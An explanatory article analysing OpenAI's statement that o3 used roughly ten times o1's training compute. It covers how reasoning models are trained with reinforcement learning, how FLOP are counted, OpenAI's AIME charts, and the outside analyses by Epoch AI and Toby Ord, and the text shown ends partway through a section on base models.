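# OpenAI's claim that o3 used ten times the reinforcement learning compute of o1

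## How reasoning models are trained and how the compute is counted

o1 and o3 are reasoning models from the American company OpenAI, that is, language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December 2024, then announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The o3 released in April is not the model that OpenAI had shown in December: ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from a nonprofit that tested both, records OpenAI's confirmation of the difference.

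At the April release, OpenAI (2025) described increasing training compute, the amount of computation used in training, by a further order of magnitude, or a factor of about ten. How much computation this adds depends on which stage of training it applies to, because some stages can use far more than others.

### Pre-training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After trillions of these adjustments, the developer has a base model.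 It can continue almost any text fluently and has learned a good deal of mathematics and programming, but pre-training does not reward it for reaching a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that reward. In its safety documentation for o1, OpenAI (2024) describes both pre-training on public, licensed and in-house data and large-scale RL that teaches the model to reason with a chain of thought. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with random parameters would almost never produce a right answer, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Developers therefore always start RL from a pre-trained model, often after a short intermediate stage in which the model imitates worked solutions.

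### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

OpenAI has described its training procedure only in general terms. The best public account of a comparable procedure is for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the training cycle.

Given a mathematics problem whose answer is 73, the model might write eight separate solutions. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) puts the usual number at anywhere from a few to hundreds per question. A simple program then compares each final answer with 73 and grades it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the code against tests instead.

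If two of the eight rollouts are correct, the grades have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean from each grade and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct rollouts somewhat more probable and those of the wrong ones somewhat less, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that generated them. The updated model attempts a new batch of problems, and the cycle repeats, several thousand times in R1's case.

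The grade covers the whole rollout, not individual steps, so a useless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive idea. Over many rollouts, though, habits that usually lead to right answers become more common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists several that o1 learned this way, including correcting its own mistakes, splitting a hard step into easier ones and switching approach when the current one fails.

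Because of the rescaling, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, since every grade then equals the mean and every score is zero. The developer has still used compute on the eight attempts. Problems therefore have to be hard for the model but not too hard. Patel and AJ describe how the developers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, used strict criteria of this kind to pick fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs for one RL stage. Training on a small set of problems can still take a lot of compute, because the model attempts each one many times.

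### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. The standard approximations come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. This is called the forward pass, and generating a token takes one of them. Training on a token also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N FLOP, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token in total.

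Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and in those cases N counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI estimates its pre-training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

RL involves both kinds of work. The model first generates each rollout, at 2N per token. The training software then runs the finished rollout through the model again, forward and backward, at 6N per token. Two recent papers, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), both add these up to 8N, which gives

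RL compute ≈ 8 × N × (number of rollouts) × (tokens per rollout).

This holds when the developer trains once on every generated token. Otherwise, generation and training must be counted separately, at 2N for each token generated and 6N for each token trained on. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of how to cut the cost of training AI agents, dropped every group of rollouts with identical grades before the update. Generation then made up 89% of the FLOP, so the total was little more than 2N per generated token, compared with 8N if every token had been trained on once.

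Other choices raise the figure. Some developers run a frozen copy of the model over each rollout to measure how far the model has drifted during training, and that extra forward pass brings the total to 10N. Some update the model several times on the same rollouts, and each additional update adds roughly 6N per token. Patel and AJ expect the large American companies to use variants of proximal policy optimization, an older OpenAI method that uses a second model to predict rewards. That second model needs its own memory and computation.

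The compute per token also grows with the length of the text, because a model processes what it has already written each time it generates a token. Kaplan and colleagues could leave this term out because they worked with passages of 1,024 tokens, but chains of thought are much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the omitted term equals 2N at around 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3, but only at around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 also uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but it counts 4 for generation (doubled because of the long text) and 4 for the backward pass. The agreement on 8 is partly a coincidence, and the formula is only a rough guide for a model of unknown design.

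### An example with invented numbers

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters (10¹¹) and rollouts of 10,000 tokens (10⁴), one rollout would take 8 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. An RL stage of 1,000 updates with 10,000 rollouts each would have 10 million rollouts and use 8 × 10²² FLOP. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 75 times as much.

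Model size, number of rollouts and rollout length multiply one another, so a developer can reach the same RL compute in quite different ways:

| Version of the invented run | Active parameters | Rollouts | Tokens per rollout | RL compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 billion | 10 million | 10,000 | 8 × 10²² |
| More rollouts | 100 billion | 100 million | 10,000 | 8 × 10²³ |
| Longer rollouts | 100 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 8 × 10²³ |
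| Some of each, and a larger model | 200 billion | 25 million | 20,000 | 8 × 10²³ |

The last three runs all use ten times the compute of the original, but they would probably produce different models and take different amounts of time. Rollouts within one update can run in parallel on many chips, while the tokens of a single rollout must be generated one after another. The original run needs at least 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million tokens in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 according to Epoch AI, that takes 2.3 days without pause. Using ten times as many rollouts per update need not add any time if the developer has enough chips. Making each rollout ten times as long raises the minimum to 23 days.

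The developer does not fully control how long rollouts are. According to Epoch AI's reading of DeepSeek's charts, R1's rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first RL phase and had reached about 8,000 by its end. As rollouts lengthen, each update takes more compute even if the developer changes nothing.

A run's FLOP count also doesn't determine its chip-hours or its cost in dollars, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's chips used about 23% of their capacity in pre-training. If that share is different in RL, or changes between models, two runs' ratio in FLOP will differ from their ratio in cost.

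### Training compute and inference compute

Patel and AJ call RL "inference heavy" because so much of the work is generating rollouts. The phrase can be confused with inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer its users. Generating a token takes about 2N operations in both cases, but RL compute is used once, to change the model's parameters, whereas inference compute is needed for every question and doesn't change them.

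In the invented example, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 40 million such answers would use as much compute as the RL stage. A user can also increase the compute for a single question by letting the model write for longer or having it answer many times. OpenAI reported that repeated attempts raised o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, without further training. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. A test score therefore reflects inference compute as well as training, and a comparison between two models can mislead if one was allowed to write more.

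### The AIME and logarithmic axes

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, gives them three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The test suits AI developers because a program can grade the answers instantly, a blind guess is right only about once in a thousand tries, and the questions are hard. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, solved only about 12% of those from 2024. However, the two versions set each year have only 30 questions in total, so each question is worth more than three percentage points.

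OpenAI's charts plot accuracy on this test against compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples of compute instead of equal amounts added. Each step in the table below is a tenfold increase in compute, or one order of magnitude. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Steps to the right | Compute, relative to the start | Compute added by this step | Accuracy |
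|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 35% |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 65% |

On a logarithmic scale, the results lie on a straight line and progress looks steady, but each 15-point gain requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Distances between the marks can also be misread, since halfway between 1 and 10 is about 3.2, not 5.5.

Shen and colleagues, who trained small models to solve chess puzzles, found that a line of this kind describes the early part of RL well. They write it as

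R = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles solved after RL compute C, R₀ is the share at some reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. They use the line only as a local approximation to an S-shaped curve that flattens in the end, as it must, because no model can solve more than all of the puzzles.

A logarithmic axis can also omit the amounts of compute. If the chart marks the factors of ten, a reader can still measure how many times more compute one point took than another, but can't tell whether the starting point was 10²⁰ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

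## What OpenAI said and showed

OpenAI published its first compute chart for a reasoning model on 12 September 2024, the day it released o1-preview. The chart, in the launch post, consists of two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, which is the share of problems it solves with a single attempt. The left plot shows accuracy against training compute and the right plot shows it against test-time compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy climbs steadily in both. OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

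OpenAI was more specific about the left plot in the sentence introducing the plots, where it wrote of "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)", so in September 2024 the company was using "train-time compute" as another name for RL compute. It added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pre-training, but didn't list them.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from both horizontal axes, but readers can still estimate the range of a logarithmic axis from its tick marks, which get closer together before each power of ten. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, Toby Ord concluded that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. By his reading, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% in the training plot and from about 20% to 80% in the inference plot. These percentages are Ord's estimates from the plots, and OpenAI has not stated them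 in writing.

They also don't quite match the score OpenAI reported for o1 in the same post, 74% with one attempt per problem. The training plot stops below that score, while the inference plot goes above it. OpenAI said it tested o1 at the maximum inference setting unless it specified otherwise, so it most likely gave the model less time to think for the training plot. The top right point of that plot may therefore not represent the finished o1 as OpenAI tested it elsewhere.

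### The version with relative numbers

A second version of the two plots has major tick marks and numbers on the compute axes. The numbers give each point's compute as a multiple of another's, not in FLOP or chip-hours. Ord reproduces this version in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the preprint that followed his essay in November 2025, and takes it as confirmation that the axes span a factor of 100.

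Ord made small changes to his text between October and November that reflect the new evidence. In October he wrote that the original plot "almost certainly" showed a rise from 20% to 80% for 100 times the inference compute, and in November he dropped the qualifier. He also changed his complaint that OpenAI had removed "all numbers" from the plots to "all absolute numbers".

It is less clear where OpenAI published the labelled version. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the two OpenAI items from that year in his reference list are the release posts for o3 and the later GPT-5, and he cites those elsewhere as 2025a and 2025b. The source is probably *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, an OpenAI paper from February 2025, though Ord's citation doesn't confirm this. Its passage on the development of o1 includes a figure on competition mathematics with the same pairing of additional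 RL training and additional test-time compute.

If the paper is the source, it also removes some doubt about what the left-hand axis measures. In the text beside the figure, OpenAI's researchers refer to "the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) compute" and use no broader term that could include pre-training.

### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily broadcasts. Staff attributed the new model to further scaling of reinforcement learning, but not in the broadcast. *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Coconote's machine-made transcript of the broadcast, contains test scores, a demonstration and an invitation to safety researchers, but nothing about training compute.

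Viewers that day saw a chart of results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. According to Simon Willison's live notes, the horizontal axis was labelled "Compute Per Task", which means inference compute, though it is easy to mistake for training compute. The o1 models scored between 8% and 32%, while o3 scored 75.7% at a low compute setting and 87.5% at a high one. The same o3 model scored higher at the second setting because it was allowed to work for longer. The chart doesn't show how much more training o3 had received than o1.

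Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said in the broadcast that o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME mathematics competition and o1 scored 83.3%. o3's score corresponds to 29 of the 30 questions set in a year, and Chen said it often missed just one. o1's score matches its September result using the most common of 64 answers, which was higher than its single-attempt result. Chen didn't say aloud how many attempts either score was based on, so the improvement on a single attempt could be larger or smaller than the 13-point difference.

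### The February 2025 paper

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI's researchers published two months before o3's release, says the model was trained with "significantly greater compute resources than o1" but does not give a multiple.

The paper presents OpenAI's reasoning models as successive stages of increasing RL. o1 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, and the paper attributes the gain to additional RL compute. The next stage was o1-ioi, a version of o1 built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The researchers made it by resuming RL from a saved copy of o1 and concentrating on difficult programming problems. They then tested early copies of o3, which they describe as "even further trained with RL".

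OpenAI's o1 was rated 1673 on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests and rates the competitors, and o1-ioi was rated 1807. A hand-built procedure for choosing among many candidate programs raised o1-ioi's rating to 2214. An early version of o3 was rated 2724 without one. OpenAI presented this as evidence that more reinforcement learning could replace strategies designed by people. The comparison can't isolate the effect of compute, because the models may also have differed in their training problems and algorithms.

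The paper also shows that "o3" referred to more than one version of the model during these months. The version that produced the olympiad results was later than the one rated on Codeforces and had seen more recent training data. The final model was different again. Any multiple between "o1" and "o3" depends on which saved copy of each model OpenAI meant, and OpenAI did not specify this in the paper or its later statements.

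### The release post

The tenfold figure derives from OpenAI's release post of 16 April 2025. Under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", OpenAI reported that large-scale RL follows the same trend the company had seen in pre-training its GPT models, with more compute producing better performance. OpenAI said it had retraced that path in RL, pushing "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", and still saw clear gains.

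The sentence mentions RL and then uses the wider term "training compute". Given the heading and the preceding clause, this most naturally means compute for RL, but on its own it could also mean total training compute. The sentence also doesn't give a starting point. "Additional" implies an earlier model or an earlier set of experiments, and o1 is the obvious one because OpenAI compares o3 with it in the next sentence.

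In the same phrase, OpenAI also claimed a tenfold increase in "inference-time reasoning". It didn't define the unit, which could be the number of tokens in a chain of thought or the compute per answer. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that o3 usually answers in under a minute and that it expected o3 to be cheaper than o1 for most real use. These statements are compatible with the tenfold increase if it refers to the longest thinking OpenAI tried rather than to a typical answer. OpenAI also claimed that o3 outperforms o1 at equal cost and response time, and that its performance keeps improving when it is allowed to think for longer.

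In the post's section on costs, OpenAI compares o1 with o3 on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. These charts plot accuracy against the estimated cost of running the models, so, like the inference plot from September 2024, they don't measure training compute. The chart of training compute appeared in the livestream.

### What the presenters said

OpenAI broadcast a presentation of o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini, on release day. Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview* is a transcript of the broadcast, again machine-made. It has no speaker labels and garbles technical terms, turning GPT-4 into "GVD4" and AIME into "Amy". It is good evidence for the substance of what the presenters said, but weaker evidence for their exact words and for who said them.

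Two researchers, introduced as Wenda and Ana, presented the training and test results, with Chen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joining in. After a comparison of running costs, one speaker said that OpenAI had used "more than 10 times the training compute" of o1 to produce o3. The speaker then said that scores on tests such as the AIME kept rising as OpenAI scaled up the compute plotted on the horizontal axis.

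The next speaker, probably Chen, connected the result to RL and compared it with the GPT series, where OpenAI had found that performance improved predictably with pre-training. He said the aim now was to do the same kind of scaling in RL and show that more RL compute brings commensurate gains (the transcript has "commentary gains", presumably a mishearing). Somebody then asked what o4 would look like, and the joking answer was that it would score 110% if one extended the line.

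In the transcript, a presenter says the multiple aloud and names o1 as the baseline, and the next remark is about RL compute. Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis, the best-known outside analysis of the chart, included a note that the presenters "did not verbally clarify any details" beyond what the chart showed. That note is right only in the narrower sense that nobody gave an amount, a unit or a definition of what OpenAI had counted.

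OpenAI had changed more than the amount of compute. At the start of the broadcast, the hosts credited the new models to "continued algorithmic advances" in RL as well as to scaling. They also said that OpenAI had trained the models to use tools, which it hadn't done with its earlier reasoning models. But the February paper describes o1 as trained to write and run code in a secure environment. Tool use still played a much larger part in o3, and OpenAI wrote in the release post that it had taught the models to use tools through RL.

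Tools can make rollouts long. In a demonstration, o3 fixed a bug in a mathematics program using 22 exchanges with a virtual computer and about 16,000 tokens, and the presenter called this one of the shorter examples. On such tasks the model averaged 37 exchanges and sometimes needed more than 100. These figures describe the finished model, but if its training included similar tasks, some of the additional compute will have gone into longer rollouts on new types of problem, and not only into more of the mathematics and programming practice that o1 received.

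### The livestream chart

OpenAI showed the chart about 19 minutes into the broadcast. It plots AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis, with the o3 points to the right of the o1 points. Ord reads the o1 points as covering three orders of magnitude and the o3 points as covering one more. Accuracy rises from about 26% at the left to about 88% at the right. Epoch AI independently put the first o1 point at around 25% and found four orders of magnitude between it and the final o3 point.

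OpenAI stated the tenfold increase and also showed it on the chart, as the distance between the last o1 point and the last o3 point. Everything to the left of the last o1 point represents earlier or smaller amounts of training. By Ord's reading, the whole chart covers four successive factors of ten, or 10,000 in total, but only the last factor of ten separates the two models.

The chart shows no absolute amounts of compute, and neither Ord nor Epoch AI reports any wording on it that specifies which stage of training the axis measures. Epoch AI infers from the scores that the axis most likely refers to RL compute.

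It is also not obvious which AIME the chart uses. OpenAI had reported several scores for the two models, and they came from different exams and ways of testing:

| Model | When OpenAI gave the score | Exam | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | 2024 | One attempt | 74.4% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 2024 | Most common of 64 answers | 83.3% |
| o3 | December 2024 | Not stated aloud | Not stated aloud | 96.7% |
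| o3 | April 2025, release post | 2025 | One attempt, with Python | 98.4% |
| o3 | April 2025, livestream chart | Unclear | Unclear | About 88%, as Ord reads it |

The chart's end point is well below both of the other o3 scores. The 98.4% came from o3 with access to Python, which lets a model solve some AIME problems by trying every possibility. OpenAI warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools. The 96.7% came from the December version of o3. In the April broadcast, a presenter explained that the released o3 was "not as benchmark optimized" as the December version because OpenAI had made it cheaper to run and more useful in practice. Its GPQA score was also lower, at a little over 83%, down from 87.7% in December.

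Ord says the chart uses "another version" of the AIME from the one in the o1 plots. Those plots date from September 2024, before the 2025 exam existed, so his description suggests the chart uses the 2025 exam, the other year whose results OpenAI discussed in the release post. He doesn't explain how he could tell, and identifying the exam from the chart's end point would require scores for the released o3 on both exams under the same conditions.

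The livestream chart doesn't necessarily continue the September 2024 training plot. That plot ended at about 66%, the new one begins at about 26%, and no published point links the two. They may use different exams, different amounts of thinking time, and different saved copies of o1.

### How the claim changed in retelling

News reports carried the claim within hours. In *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that, according to OpenAI, o3 took about ten times as much computing power to train as o1. A reader could easily take this to mean all of each model's training, including pre-training.

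A month later, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had described a tenfold increase in training compute, "almost certainly referring to reasoning training compute", by which Epoch AI meant the RL stage. The Decoder, a German technology news site, then reported on Epoch AI's analysis but attributed this narrower interpretation to OpenAI itself, writing that the company says it trained o3 with ten times as much "reasoning compute" as o1.

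| Source | Increase | Compute named | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's February 2025 paper | "Significantly greater" | Compute resources | o1 |
| OpenAI's release post | An additional order of magnitude | Training compute, in a passage on RL | Not named |
| OpenAI's livestream | More than 10 times | Training compute, then RL compute in the next remark | o1 |
| Kahn | About 10 times | Computing power to train | o1 |
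| Epoch AI | 10 times | Training compute, interpreted as RL | o1 |
| The Decoder | 10 times | Reasoning compute | o1 |

OpenAI's wordings also differ slightly. "More than 10 times" sets a minimum, while "an order of magnitude" in ordinary technical usage is a round figure that could mean 8 or 15 times. As far as outsiders can measure it, the chart supports a value close to ten, but neither the chart nor the wordings establish an exact multiple.

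In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts gave a talk that included a bar chart of compute for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and future models. He called the bars schematic but directionally right. They are therefore evidence of where OpenAI expected its training to go, but their heights don't provide a second estimate of the ratio between o1 and o3.

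## Which compute grew tenfold

The tenfold increase could apply to all of o3's training, as Kahn's wording in Fortune suggests, or only to the RL stage, as Epoch AI and Ord believe.

The difference is large because RL was probably a small part of the training compute for the first reasoning models. In Ord's illustration, if RL brought o1's total to 1.01 times its pre-training compute, ten times as much RL would bring o3's total to 1.1 times, and overall training compute would have grown by only about 9%. The table below shows o3's compute under each reading, with o1's pre-training set at 100 units and its RL at Ord's illustrative 1% of that.

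| Case | o1 (pre-training + RL) | o3 (pre-training + RL) | Growth in total | Growth in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL grows tenfold, same base model | 100 + 1 | 100 + 10 | 1.09 times | 10 times |
| Total grows tenfold, same base model | 100 + 1 | 100 + 910 | 10 times | 910 times |
| Total grows tenfold, base model with ten times the pre-training | 100 + 1 | 1,000 + 10 | 10 times | 10 times |

If total training compute grew tenfold on the same base model, and o1's RL used little compute, o3's RL would have used about nine times as much compute as its pre-training. A larger RL share for o1 would make that multiple higher. If o1's RL used 20% as much compute as its pre-training, which is Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, o3's RL would have used 11 times as much as its pre-training.

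That conflicts with what people in and around the industry said at the time. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that laboratories were generally spending little on RL compared with pre-training. Dan Roberts of OpenAI said much the same in his May talk (transcribed in Chinese in Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?*, 2025). He said that GPT-4o's compute was all pre-training, that OpenAI had added some RL compute for o1, and that o3 had perhaps a little more. He expected RL to dominate only in the more distant future. The bars in his chart were schematic, but "a little more" would be an odd way to describe RL at nine times pre-training.

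Total compute could also have grown tenfold because the base model had far more pre-training, in which case both readings would be true. The little evidence on o3's size doesn't support this. In OpenAI's developer documentation, the page *o3* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and the page *o1* lists $15 and $60. The lower prices may mean that o3 is smaller, though prices also fall for reasons unrelated to size, such as competition and better software. With half of o1's active parameters, o3 would have needed 20 times as many training tokens to use ten times the pre-training compute.

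### Epoch AI's argument from the chart

Epoch AI reached the RL reading mainly from the livestream chart. Its main argument has three premises:

1. The first o1 point lies four orders of magnitude to the left of the final o3 point.
2. The model at that first point scores about 25% on the AIME.
3. A model with one ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could not score 25%.

If all three are true, the axis can't show total training compute, and RL compute is the obvious alternative.

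The first two premises are measurements from the chart, and they closely match Ord's. The third needs outside evidence. Epoch AI notes that leading models struggled with the AIME until late 2024. According to the results table in OpenAI's launch post for o1, GPT-4o, which was fully pre-trained, solved 9.3% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each. The first o1 point on the chart is well over twice as high. One ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens is about 1.5 billion, and a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would have learned very little mathematics from so little text.

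Epoch AI also argues that if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training, which would make little sense. Some arithmetic strengthens this argument. If the o1 points are saved copies from a single RL run on a finished base model, each copy's total includes all of the pre-training compute, so no point can lie to the left of that amount. If RL added 1% to the total, the o1 points would all lie within 0.004 orders of magnitude of each other and form a vertical stack. To spread them over three orders of magnitude, OpenAI would have needed 999 times as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

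This second argument would not apply if each o1 point were a separate small model, because none of them would need unfinished pre-training. Developers sometimes train a series of much smaller models to predict how a large one will turn out. In his talk, for example, Roberts showed a chart from the GPT-4 launch on which small experiments had accurately predicted the large model's final loss (its error at predicting text). Epoch AI allows for this possibility in a footnote, saying that its third premise is safer for a saved copy of full-sized o1 than for a smaller, more efficient model. Even so, the small model would have had to beat GPT-4o by a wide margin with a tiny fraction of the compute.

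Epoch AI's argument also assumes, without saying so, that OpenAI used the same definition of compute for both curves. The evidence comes from the low end of the o1 curve, but the tenfold increase is the distance between the last o1 point and the last o3 point. The conclusion applies to the spoken "more than 10 times" only if the presenter meant the quantity on the axis.

Both assumptions are reasonable. The o1 and o3 curves share one axis, and the tenfold figure OpenAI stated aloud matches the distance between them on that axis. The o3 points also roughly continue the o1 trend, and Ord compares both with a single sloping line. A big change in the definition of compute would have moved the o3 points sideways, off that line.

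However, the chart can't rule out a smaller difference, such as a factor of two, in how OpenAI counted the two models' compute. By Ord's reading, accuracy rises by 62 percentage points over four orders of magnitude of compute, or about 15.5 points for each. Counting o3's compute twice as generously as o1's would move o3's points to the right by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That is equivalent to a vertical difference of less than five percentage points, or about one and a half questions on a 30-question test.

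OpenAI's wording is separate evidence for the RL reading. Its release post introduced the order-of-magnitude increase with the words "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL". OpenAI had equated RL with train-time compute since o1's launch, and its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* captioned the corresponding figure "Additional RL training". When Roberts returned to the o1 training plot in his talk, he said that the training was RL.

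No one at OpenAI is on record saying in a single sentence that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1. But the chart and the wording support each other, and Epoch AI seems about right to say that the tenfold increase was "almost certainly" in RL compute.

### What counts as RL compute

Even if the tenfold figure refers to RL compute, it's unclear what OpenAI included in it. Epoch AI cautions that outsiders don't know how the company measures training compute for reasoning models. Leaving out part of the training compute would change the multiple only if that part made up a different share of the total for each model. o3's training probably differed from o1's in several ways, including much heavier use of tools.

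Generating rollouts is the largest item that OpenAI's figure may or may not include. In an invented example, o1's run generates one unit of tokens and trains on all of them. Generation takes 2 units of compute and the updates take 6, for a total of 8. o3's run generates 17.5 units of tokens, but the training software discards many rollouts and trains on only 7.5 units. Generation takes 35 units of compute and the updates take 45, for a total of 80, or ten times as much. For the same two runs, the multiple would be 7.5 if OpenAI counted only the updates and 17.5 if it counted only generation.

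Grading can also take a lot of compute. A program that compares two numbers uses almost none, but Patel and AJ explain that developers use language models as judges where no program can check the answer, and they say that OpenAI trained o1 partly this way. A judge has to read the rollout, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a judge as large as the model in training would add about a quarter to the usual 8. Tool use also takes compute. When a model runs code or browses the web during training, most of those environments run on ordinary processors, not AI chips. OpenAI may well have left that work out of a figure for training compute, although o3 probably needed far more of it than o1.

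Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, is harder to classify. Microsoft and Nvidia used it on Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra before RL, with solutions written partly by other reasoning models. Epoch AI says such differences make it unclear what counts as reasoning training. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that OpenAI also combined RL with this kind of fine-tuning. One way to produce the solutions, according to the post, is to have a strong model attempt a problem 1,000 times and keep the most common answer.

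Training on one of those solutions takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Producing it takes 1,000 attempts at 2 FLOP each, or 2,000 in total, assuming a model of the same size. The tenfold figure could depend heavily on whether OpenAI counted those attempts as part of o3's training or as ordinary use of an older model. Patel and AJ know of at least one laboratory that generates synthetic training data on chips that would otherwise be idle when customer demand is low. They call this compute effectively free, and a tally of training compute might easily omit it.

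"RL" covers more than one kind of training. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese distinguished the o-series training from this method and compared it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The chart probably shows the kind of RL he was describing, but OpenAI also trained o3 to be more useful in conversation and hasn't said exactly which training the chart counts.

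Failed runs and experiments also use compute. According to Epoch AI, developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to find out which problems and reward methods work, and developing a reasoning model could take far more compute in total than its main run. Even the more open companies publish nothing about this. The chart most likely leaves this extra compute out, because each point represents one saved copy of a model and the compute that produced it, and a failed experiment doesn't fit on such a curve. The presenter's phrase about the compute OpenAI "put in" to produce o3 is looser and could include it.

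OpenAI also didn't give a unit, and the multiple in chip-hours may differ from the multiple in FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia generated rollouts in 8-bit and updated the model in 16-bit. If OpenAI switched from 16-bit to 8-bit generation between o1 and o3, o3's generation would have taken less chip time per FLOP. Long rollouts have the opposite effect. Patel and AJ describe chips sitting partly idle when some rollouts finish well before others, and models losing time while they wait for tools to respond. With enough waiting, ten times the FLOP would take more than ten times the chip-hours.

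### Which o3, and on which base model

The multiple also depends on which version of o3 OpenAI plotted, the December 2024 preview or the April 2025 release. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview handled only text and that its training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It said the released model also accepts images, was fine-tuned for chat and products, and was not trained directly on ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also described the released model as smaller than the preview, with a different architecture. ARC Prize itself reports only that it is a different model, so the claim about size is second-hand.

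OpenAI showed the chart at the April launch, so it presumably describes the model released then. The presenter also talked about compute soon after a colleague had explained how the released version differed from December's, so the team knew the difference. But OpenAI's researchers had already written in February that o3 had taken significantly more compute than o1, and their results came from early copies of the model. OpenAI therefore had some large multiple in mind before it finished the released version.

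The presenters said the released model was less tuned for benchmarks, which is consistent with the chart showing either the December or the April version of o3. If it shows the April model, some of that model's compute may have gone into training that did little for AIME scores. If it shows the December model, OpenAI has never given a compute multiple for the o3 it released to customers.

The choice of version matters most if the two had different base models. OpenAI hasn't said which base models it used, but outsiders largely agree that o1 was based on GPT-4o. Patel and AJ say that OpenAI trained o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o, and the LessWrong post *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* describes o1 as built on GPT-4o's base model. AI Futures Project guesses the same.

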